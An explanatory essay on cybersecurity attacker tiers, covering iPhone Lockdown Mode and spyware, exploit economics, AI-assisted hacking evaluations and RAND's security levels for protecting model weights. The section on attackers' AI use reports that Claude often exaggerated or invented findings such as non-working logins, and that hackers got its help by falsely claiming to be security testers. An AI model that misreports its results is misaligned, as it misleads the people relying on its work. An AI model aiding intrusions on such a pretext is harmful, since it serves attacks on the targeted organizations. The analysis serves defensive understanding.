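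Citizen Lab has seen Lockdown Mode work against Pegasus. In April 2023 it described a Pegasus exploit that came in through Apple's system for controlling home devices. For a short time, some targets with Lockdown Mode on received a warning when someone tried the exploit on them. According to Tamindir's *Kilit Modu Açık iPhone 18 Pro Jailbreak Edildi*, Citizen Lab had seen no case in which it succeeded against a phone in that mode. In September 2023 Citizen Lab found another Pegasus exploit, BLASTPASS, on the phone of an employee of a civil society organization in Washington. It believed that Lockdown Mode would have blocked the attack, and Apple agreed. Unlike the April finding, which rests on real attempts against phones with the mode on, this was a judgment about how the exploit worked.

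Coruna's code stops if it detects Lockdown Mode, and heise online's *Apple* reports that some other spyware does the same. The developers may have judged that an attack would fail, or that people who turn on the mode are more likely to have an expert examine their phones.

MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reports that Apple said in March 2026 it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. PetaPixel's *Apple Threat Notifcation Sent to Users in 110 Countries* (2026) repeated the claim in August. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* quotes the head of Amnesty International's security lab, who had also seen no evidence of a successful attack. The MacRumors and MacTrast headlines go further than Apple did, because an attack could have succeeded without anyone noticing. Still, nearly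 four years without a known success is impressive, because the people who use the mode are probably the ones spyware customers most want to reach.

In early November 2026 the security company Calif published a video of researchers using a malicious PDF to take over an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* points out that the phone's user had to accept the file over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices. AirDrop works over about ten meters, so a customer in another country would have to send someone to use this route. The video doesn't contradict Apple's statement, which concerned real spyware attacks, but it shows that breaking into a phone in Lockdown Mode is possible.

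### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Few people will accept a phone that blocks most attachments. Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, works without such restrictions because it is built into the chip and the operating system, and the owner doesn't notice it.

MIE targets memory corruption, which Charrier and colleagues found in roughly 35 percent of the zero-days of 2025. A phone stores data side by side in its memory. Typically, an attacker sends a message that is too long for the space a program has reserved for it, and the excess overwrites the data stored next to that space. The attacker can use this to make the phone run code of their choice.

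MIE gives each block of memory one of 16 tags. The chip stops a program that tries to read or write a block without the matching tag. The overlong message runs into a block with a different tag, so the program crashes and the attacker gains nothing. An attacker could guess the tag, but a random guess is right only about once in 16 tries, and repeated crashes may attract attention.

MIE doesn't catch an attack that changes only data the program has legitimate access to. If a flaw lets a program change the record that lists its own permissions, for example, the tags match and the chip allows the change. In May 2026 Calif published what it believed was the first public exploit of the Mac's kernel on a chip with MIE, and Particle News describes it as this kind of attack. The researchers built it in about a week with an AI model's help, though they needed to be running a program on the Mac already.

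Calif went further in October, when it took over an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris and kept control after a restart. Apple fixed most of the flaws ten days later, iTnews reports. MIE therefore doesn't make phones safe from skilled attackers, but it removes many of the easier ways in, and a spyware company has to pay for the harder ones. Older iPhones don't have MIE, and their updates can also arrive later. Apple took four more weeks to send its oldest supported iPhones the fix for a flaw that attackers may already have used.

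### When an exploit is worth using on everyone

Someone who accepts all of this could still say that most people needn't worry about tools that cost millions. Apple says that spyware attacks are so expensive and have such a short shelf life that the vast majority of users will never face one. It did alert users in 110 countries in August 2026, a scale that a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) called "pretty unprecedented". A few months later it alerted users in 99 countries, and Smalley (2026), in *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*, reports that one recipient, the journalist Ragıp Soylu, was getting his third alert of the year. But Apple doesn't publish how many people it warns, and a few targets in each of 110 countries would still be very few people.

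The reply is right as long as the exploit is a valuable secret. Suppose an exploit is worth V to its owner while it stays secret, and each use costs c and has a chance q of exposing it. Using it on one more person makes sense only if the expected gain exceeds c + qV. If V is $2 million and q is 1 percent, the risk of exposure alone costs $20,000 per use. A government may think a journalist is worth that much, but a thief who makes an average of $200 from each vulnerable phone will not use the exploit.

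Once Apple has fixed the flaw, there is little secret left to protect, and V falls almost to zero. Even if only one visitor in twenty to a fake website still has an old version of the software, the thief makes an average of $10 per visitor and spends perhaps a few cents to attack each one, so it is now profitable to attack everybody. An update therefore protects the people who install it from the exploit, but it can increase the danger to people who don't.

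Coruna fits this pattern. The suspected Russian spies used it only on selected visitors, while the thieves used it on all visitors, nearly two years after Apple's last important fixes. An iPhone with current software was safe from Coruna. A fix had also been available to WannaCry's victims for two months before the attack. For most private people, prompt updates are therefore the main defense against second-hand tools, and Lockdown Mode is worth its inconvenience mostly for people whom a government might want to spy on.

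Organizations can't rely on this, because a single victim may be worth more than the risk of exposure. If Cl0p expected an average of $80,000 from each company it robbed, it would have had good reason to use a $2 million exploit on hundreds of them before Oracle could respond. V could also fall while the flaw is still secret. An exploit is worth about what it would cost to replace, so if AI made new ones cheap to find, thieves could afford to use them on ordinary people before an update was available.

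## How AI changes what an ordinary attacker can do

The two-tier split has always depended on expert skill being scarce and expensive. Few people can find an unknown flaw in an iPhone or work their way through a company's network, so ordinary attackers mostly guess passwords and send the same phishing message to a million people. If an AI model supplies the skill for a few dollars, people with ordinary criminal motives can carry out attacks that used to require an expert.

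AI could make it easier to find flaws and to turn them into working exploits, which is a separate and often harder job. It could also do the work specific to each victim, such as researching a company's staff or searching its network for the customer database, for thousands of victims at once.

Cheap exploits would change the calculation that protects most people from zero-days. In the earlier example, a thief who made an average of $200 per phone couldn't afford to risk a $2 million exploit on strangers. If AI cut the cost of replacing the exploit to $20,000, the same 1 percent chance of exposure would cost only $200 per use, and the thief would roughly break even. Below that price, attacking everybody before an update existed would be profitable. Francis deSouza predicts more attacks from people who "previously guarded these capabilities and used them sparingly" in *Defending Your Enterprise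 When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026). He is the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which sells defenses against such attacks.

Cheap labor would also weaken the protection most people get from not being worth a criminal's time. Suppose researching someone and writing a convincing message takes two hours, which the criminal values at $40, and one target in a hundred loses $500. The average gain is only $5 per person, so the criminal sends everyone the same crude message instead. If a model does this work for ten cents, the criminal can send everyone a personal message. This matters because Google's login checks stopped targeted attackers less often than bulk phishers.

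AI can supply some of what makes an attacker dangerous, such as skill and patience, but it can't give someone a job inside the target company or protection from the police. An abusive partner who already knows the victim's password gains little from AI.

### What the tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a company network and named it The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude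 Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

A later report, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. GPT-5.5, from the rival company OpenAI, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

The simulated networks had no one defending them and no software to block intruders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Much of Joyce's advice to organizations was about detecting intruders who are already inside, which the simulations leave out. The AI Security Institute therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. This is still worrying because many real networks are weakly defended.

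The institute also tracks progress with shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and almost 6-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

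The test had become too easy to measure how much better Mythos Preview was. It contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The AI Security Institute also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes results comparable but understates what an attacker with a bigger budget could do. On the other hand, the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

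Anthropic's tests help distinguish a model's ability to find flaws from its ability to exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, started with flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Mozilla's Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that this ability to build complete attacks worried them most.

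Mythos Preview also found flaws that it couldn't exploit. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a computer remotely but, as far as Carlini and colleagues report, not take it over. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. The imaginary thief broke even at $20,000, but a flaw that crashes a server is much less useful to a thief than a chain of exploits that takes over a phone. In another test, the model combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox.

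The most direct evidence about unskilled attackers is an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues, who write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs, and Anthropic was describing its own product.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check. The AI Security Institute's results are independent evidence that Mythos Preview is unusually good at carrying out attacks, but they don't settle whether it is better at finding flaws. If Schneier is right, defenders are worse off, because attackers could get similar help from models that are easier to obtain.

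### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defenses.

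Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed ten minutes of attention, one operator could supervise six break-ins at once.

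The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting logins that didn't work. The case shows that a campaign of this size no longer needs a large team, but it doesn't show what a beginner could do, because the operators were well funded and professional. They mostly used free, widely available tools, so other groups could copy much of the setup.

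Within a year, others had done so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and got into at least four sites. In another attack, the activist copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist is an ordinary attacker under the two-tier split, but installing every available WordPress update would not have protected those four sites.

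Another group included two Chinese undergraduates. They set up Claude to search unsupervised for flaws in network equipment, and it found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company, so they weren't beginners either. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Anthropic picked these cases because they were the most notable it had seen, so they don't show how common such attackers are.

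In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk by who the attacker was, how much the AI contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. The attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, whereas the two-tier split is based on the assumption that more skilled attackers are more dangerous.

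Better detection may explain part of the rise, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts they had enough detail about. Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two thirds had it write malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into.

In May 2026 Google reported what it called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the flaw was in a popular web-based tool for managing computers and let attackers bypass two-factor authentication. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many victims at once, which would make sense if it had been cheap to make. Mistakes in their code probably spoiled the plan, and the tool's developers have fixed the flaw. Google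 Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the original report, describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale.

Intelligence agencies also gain from AI. A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard had AI check whether security products recognized its malicious software. If they did, the AI rewrote the software until they no longer recognized it. When Kaspersky detected the Triangulation attackers' tools, the attackers lost expensive tools, but detection sets an attacker back much less if a model can rebuild the tools overnight. Zero-days are harder to replace, because rewriting the program around an exploit doesn't reopen a flaw that Apple has fixed.

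### The shrinking time before attacks

In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, cites Google's figures for the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw. In 2018 that time was 63 days. The latest estimate is minus seven days, which means that attacks begin, on average, a week before defenders have a fix.

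An average can't support CERT-EU's conclusion that attackers typically strike before a fix exists. If attackers exploited half of the flaws 30 days before the fix and the other half 16 days after it, the average would be minus seven days, but prompt updates would still protect people against half of the flaws. The average also leaves out flaws that attackers never exploit, which are the majority.

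AI can't have caused the whole change, since much of it probably came before models could write exploits. Spyware companies and criminals such as Cl0p were already using zero-days. But AI may shorten the time further, because a published fix helps attackers work out what was wrong, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also turn known flaws into exploits.

### Whether defenders can keep up

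This evidence may mean that ordinary attackers are becoming intermediate ones, so ordinary diligence no longer stops them. More hopeful observers think defenders can use the same tools to fix the flaws first, while AI companies keep the strongest models away from criminals. They add that most intruders still use stolen logins, which AI hasn't made any harder to protect.

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by late May 2026. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. If this work continued long enough and users installed the fixes, the software would become much harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders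 to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but warn of a difficult period first.

People can't fix flaws as fast as the model finds them. Besides its work with partners, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and the projects had fixed 75. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. That count was early, since developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public.

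Fixes were still few in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public list, out of 26,153 findings the company claimed. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. The list marked 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicates, more than it marked as fixed. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the developers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws and so has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check his count against the list. If many of the findings are minor or wrong, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but somebody still has to read them all to find the serious ones.

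Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders time to do this. As far as Anthropic knows, the restrictions have worked. None of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report involved a Mythos-class model, and one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. But the attackers in those cases did their damage with generally available models. Some used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so those customers paid for the AI and the activity appeared to be theirs.

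One company's restrictions also matter less once another company has a similar model, and GPT-5.5 soon equaled Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones. Criminals have even more freedom with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone can run a copy, and no company can ban a user. CERT-EU notes that users can remove the safeguards with further training. It thinks the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed, especially for coding, but that the most advanced exploit-building will probably remain limited to closed models for longer.

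In October 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months on average. It used an index of general ability, so the gap for hacking could be longer, and the figure may have changed. Anthropic found that developers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, and CERT-EU puts a typical company's cycle for installing fixes at 30 to 60 days. Together these steps take 44 to 74 of the roughly 90 days, which leaves 16 to 46 days to find a flaw, check it and report it. Mozilla could do that for its own browser, but a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports probably couldn't. Even if it could, many of the companies that use its code would probably install the fix late, judging by Verizon's figures on unfixed flaws.

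If the gap for building exploits were a year, defenders would have much more time to install fixes, but the delay wouldn't help a company that never installs them.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that software flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row. They accounted for 32 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, close to Verizon's figure, which weakens the claim that most intruders use stolen logins. But about two thirds of the intrusions began in other ways, and logins remain important even to attackers who use AI. Anthropic found that most intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion, began with stolen logins or access keys. One used one stolen key to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AI made the theft faster, but protecting the key would still have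 prevented it.

### Which precautions keep their value

In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued a joint warning about AI. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that AI will transform attack and defense, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The officials recommend five measures that they admit are not new: exposing fewer systems, updating faster, replacing software that no longer gets fixes, strengthening logins and preparing for break-ins. The last measure departs from the sufficiency claim because it assumes that some attackers will succeed even against organizations that follow the other four.

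Waiting to install updates has become much riskier. Suppose attackers start using a flaw 60 days after its fix appears. Someone who updates after 30 days is never exposed to them. If AI helps attackers start after three days, the same person is exposed for 27 days, while someone who updates within a day is still safe. Even prompt updates can't stop attacks that begin before a fix exists. While a company tests a fix, it may need to disconnect the affected system or limit access to it.

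Looking for clumsy writing is much less useful than it was. Bad spelling and a generic greeting used to give many criminals away, but a model can write fluent messages that mention the reader's job and colleagues. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had automated most of its phishing, from setting up the web addresses to sending the emails. Herley already thought in 2009 that studying web addresses wasn't worth the effort, and better fakes make it even less worthwhile. Rules about what to do work better because they don't depend on noticing something wrong. Someone who never pastes commands from a web page, and who calls a known number before sending money, is protected even when the message looks perfect.

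Phishing-resistant logins, such as security keys and passkeys, still work against more convincing fake pages because those pages have the wrong address. They don't protect someone tricked into approving an attacker's device through the genuine login page, which was the Russian group's main way in. Organizations can often disable this type of device approval if nobody needs it.

Exposing fewer services helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet. A home user can turn off remote access to the router, and a company can shut down old servers and move its management tools onto its internal network. AI may find a flaw in such a tool in an afternoon, but an attacker on the internet still has to reach the tool to exploit it. The criminals in Google's report had a zero-day that bypassed a tool's second login factor. A mass attack would not have reached companies that kept the tool off the public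 internet, even before the flaw was publicly known.

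## Graded attacker scales and the theft of AI models

Defenders can place attackers on a scale with several levels instead of sorting them into two groups. They can then ask what would stop a criminal group or a dishonest employee, which keeps defenses such as a strict help desk in the plan.

### Three classes and six tiers

Engineers were using scales like this long before Mickens wrote his essay. In 1991 Abraham and three colleagues at IBM were designing hardware to protect the encryption keys behind financial transactions. To decide how much tampering it should withstand, they divided attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders may be very bright but don't know the system well, and they usually look for an existing weakness. Knowledgeable insiders have technical training and may have access to most of the system. Funded organizations can assemble teams of specialists, invent new attacks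 and recruit insiders.

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers into six tiers to study whether American military systems would keep working during a cyberattack. Attackers in the bottom two tiers use flaws that other people have found, while those in the middle two find new ones. The top two tiers are for states that create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product before the customer receives it, and those in the highest tier combine hacking with spies and military force. The Mossad's pager operation would belong near the top. The board doubted that the military's most important systems would survive an attack at that level, so it recommended protecting a limited set of forces, including nuclear weapons, well enough that the United States could still strike back.

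### Five kinds of operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, contains the most detailed attacker scale for AI companies. It examines what it would take to stop someone from stealing a leading AI model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two models that were among the best of their time had already leaked: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from people with legitimate access.

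RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Category | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers | Lone professionals, strong groups on low-priority jobs |
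| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with far less | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from various professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to communications networks | Many intelligence agencies |
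| OC5: top-priority operations by top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The scale grades individual operations rather than the organizations that run them. When a strong criminal group sends the same phishing message to everyone, that operation counts as OC2. One intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A target using this scale therefore has to judge which level of operation an agency is likely to run against it, whereas Mickens treats the Mossad as the same opponent for everyone it targets.

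RAND also describes the categories as thresholds on a continuum rather than separate groups. An operation with a budget of $50,000 falls somewhere between OC2 and OC3, and capability does not jump at $10,000. Any scale that divides a continuum into steps will misplace some attackers, but the errors are smaller with five steps than with two.

### How scores become security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies and six in government national security. It listed 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights, in nine categories ranging from outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Nearly all have been used in real attacks, or experts vouched that they had.

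The experts then rated the feasibility of each route for each kind of operation from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with only basic security. A route counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other routes to finish the theft. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND combined their views into rough averages.

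| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

RAND uses the scores to help decide which defenses belong at each of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, where SL1 should stop an OC1 operation, SL2 an OC2 operation, and so on. It recommends defenses against an attack route starting at the lowest category that scores above 1. For a single zero-day, that is OC2, where the chance of success is between 20 and 40 percent, so the defenses begin at SL2. They include paying outsiders who report flaws. At SL3, the company assumes that attackers have a zero-day. It removes as much as it can of the software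 they could reach and puts two independent layers of security around the weights, so that one flaw isn't enough. SL4 calls for four layers, because OC4 attackers may have many zero-days, and SL5 calls for eight.

If the layers are independent, an attacker with a 50 percent chance of getting through any one layer has a 25 percent chance of getting through all of them at SL3, about 6 percent at SL4 and 0.4 percent at SL5. But layers that share a weakness count as only one. Bybit's approvers, for example, all relied on the same website.

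The scoring has a weakness at the low end. RAND calls a route with a score of 1 "likely infeasible," but that score covers any chance of success up to 20 percent. If the chance is 15 percent and ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 percent. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, and a famous AI company should expect many of them.

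The scores also describe conditions in 2024. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly, including deceiving employees and cracking passwords, but finding zero-days wasn't one of them. Since then, a lone activist has used Claude to exploit an unknown flaw in WordPress, and Anthropic has found dozens of flaws in OpenBSD for less than $20,000, which is much closer to the budget for OC2 than for OC3. A WordPress flaw won't give anyone access to well-guarded weights, but if AI raises the amateurs' score for zero-days from 1 to 2, the defenses would have to begin at SL1 under the same rule.

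### Where the biggest step is

The full set of scores gives a rough test of the exhaustiveness claim. If attackers came in two kinds, the biggest jump in ability should be between criminals and intelligence agencies. Instead, it is between a lone professional (OC2) and a crime syndicate or insider (OC3). The number of routes that score above 1 is 10 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and 38 for OC5. The average scores also rise most between OC2 and OC3, at 1.3, 1.6, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.2 for the five levels.

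RAND highlights eight routes that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, including getting an agent hired, planting a backdoor in a security product, and reading the faint signals that computers give off. According to its scores, only an OC5 operation has much chance of carrying out a ninth, a military takeover. A company that prepares only for criminals would miss these nine routes. Less capable attackers are reason enough to defend against the other 29.

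The jump at OC3 is large partly because the category is so mixed. It includes both crime syndicates, which may have a million dollars but no access to the company, and disgruntled researchers, who have little money but work with the weights every day. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although only some of the measures are the same. Each OC3 score is for whichever attacker in the category is best at that route, so together the scores describe an attacker who probably doesn't exist, with the syndicate's hackers and the researcher's access.

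Some scores look too low. RAND gives an OC2 operation at most a 20 percent chance of usefully bribing someone, but Lapsus$ found phone shop employees who would transfer a victim's number for $500 to $1,000. That is well within OC2's $10,000 budget, and it could help an attacker at a company that still sends login codes by text message. North Korean workers have also got jobs at hundreds of companies, probably for far less than $10 million each. Most of those jobs presumably gave no access to anything as valuable as model weights, so the low score for getting an agent hired may still be about right for jobs that do.

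The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed most about methods outside ordinary hacking, such as physical break-ins, spies and tampering with the supply chain. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so people without access to classified information have little evidence to go on. Opinions about defense differed even more. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against everyone. Others repeated the futility claim, saying no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

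### Where Anthropic drew the line

At least one AI company has divided attackers into two groups in its own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which was meant to stop activists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, and state programs that use standard methods against many targets at once. The standard did not cover state programs that single out Anthropic, about ten other groups with a state's resources or backing, or "sophisticated" insiders, roughly those with lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights.

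This line is much higher than Mickens's, since a good password and some care won't stop a crime syndicate. It also splits OC3, with the syndicates on one side and some of the insiders on the other, so "defended up to OC3" would be misleading. Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do, not because it considered defense futile. That is a reasonable argument about misuse, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants to steal the weights to catch up in AI.

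Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company no longer promises to pause development whenever it lacks adequate safeguards, and it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A model's protection may therefore depend partly on how close competitors are.

### Preparing for the strongest attackers

SL5, the level meant for OC5 operations, is defined cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by leading agencies. SL4 is defined more firmly, as a system that "can likely thwart" most of their standard operations. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

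At SL5, the company keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, and nobody works with them unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or gets them from an extremely reliable source. Security comes before keeping the service running, so an engineer can't plug in an outside laptop to find out why an important system failed.

This plan has a large gap. A company that sells access to its models over the internet can't keep every copy of the weights on an isolated network. RAND makes an exception for the copies in use and calls for research into special hardware to protect them. The experts were enthusiastic about one partial solution, confidential computing, in which the processor protects data while working on it, but it wasn't yet ready for this purpose in 2024.

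SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. Its members want American AI companies to be able to turn on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. They think SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems begin automating AI research, unless there is a special effort to build it sooner.

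The first revision of an SL5 standard appeared in May 2026. It aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and focuses on measures that companies must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. Its security architecture section divides a site into red zones, where people and machines may handle protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to it. Red zones need shielding to keep radio signals from leaking out, and double-door entrances that stop an intruder from following an employee in. The racks that hold the model weights need their own shielding.

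The paper also leaves open whether companies can secure long-distance network links against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across distant data centers. Another open question is whether AI chips with the required security features will be available in time.

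The US government's standards agency has also shown interest in the scale. NIST (2026) put the SL5 standard and a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security.

### Protecting ideas

An AI company can protect its model weights and still lose much of what makes it successful. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the techniques and know-how that companies use to build better models. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately. Using a stolen technique requires chips, data and engineers, but a rival that has them can apply it to every later model.

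For defenders, the main difference between a model's weights and the techniques behind it is size. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, so it helps to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file. A valuable technique may fit into a few sentences, which an employee can reveal in conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about this kind of leak and about spies who work through people. They thought even an amateur could exploit some of the 44 routes on the new list, such as learning secrets from former employees who talk.

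The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that no single person has all of it. The lower levels mostly require ordinary good practice, such as telling people only what they need to know. The third level bans personal devices for AI research and requires monitoring employees for unusual behavior. The fourth allows remote work only from approved places, sets strict travel rules, and requires employees to report certain relationships. The fifth bans remote work on the protected techniques, and the company may have to provide living quarters on site.

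Those restrictions would also damage the research they protect. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, but at the top level nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most secret compartments. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered the physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether they were worth the cost. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two sides mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were worth the expense.

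### Whether SL5 is worth attempting

One objection to SL5 is that the strongest states will steal the weights anyway. The earlier answer to the claim that defense is futile was that an agency can't use its most expensive methods against everyone. That answer is weaker here, because the developer of the world's best model, like Hezbollah, may well be one of the few targets that justify an OC5 operation.

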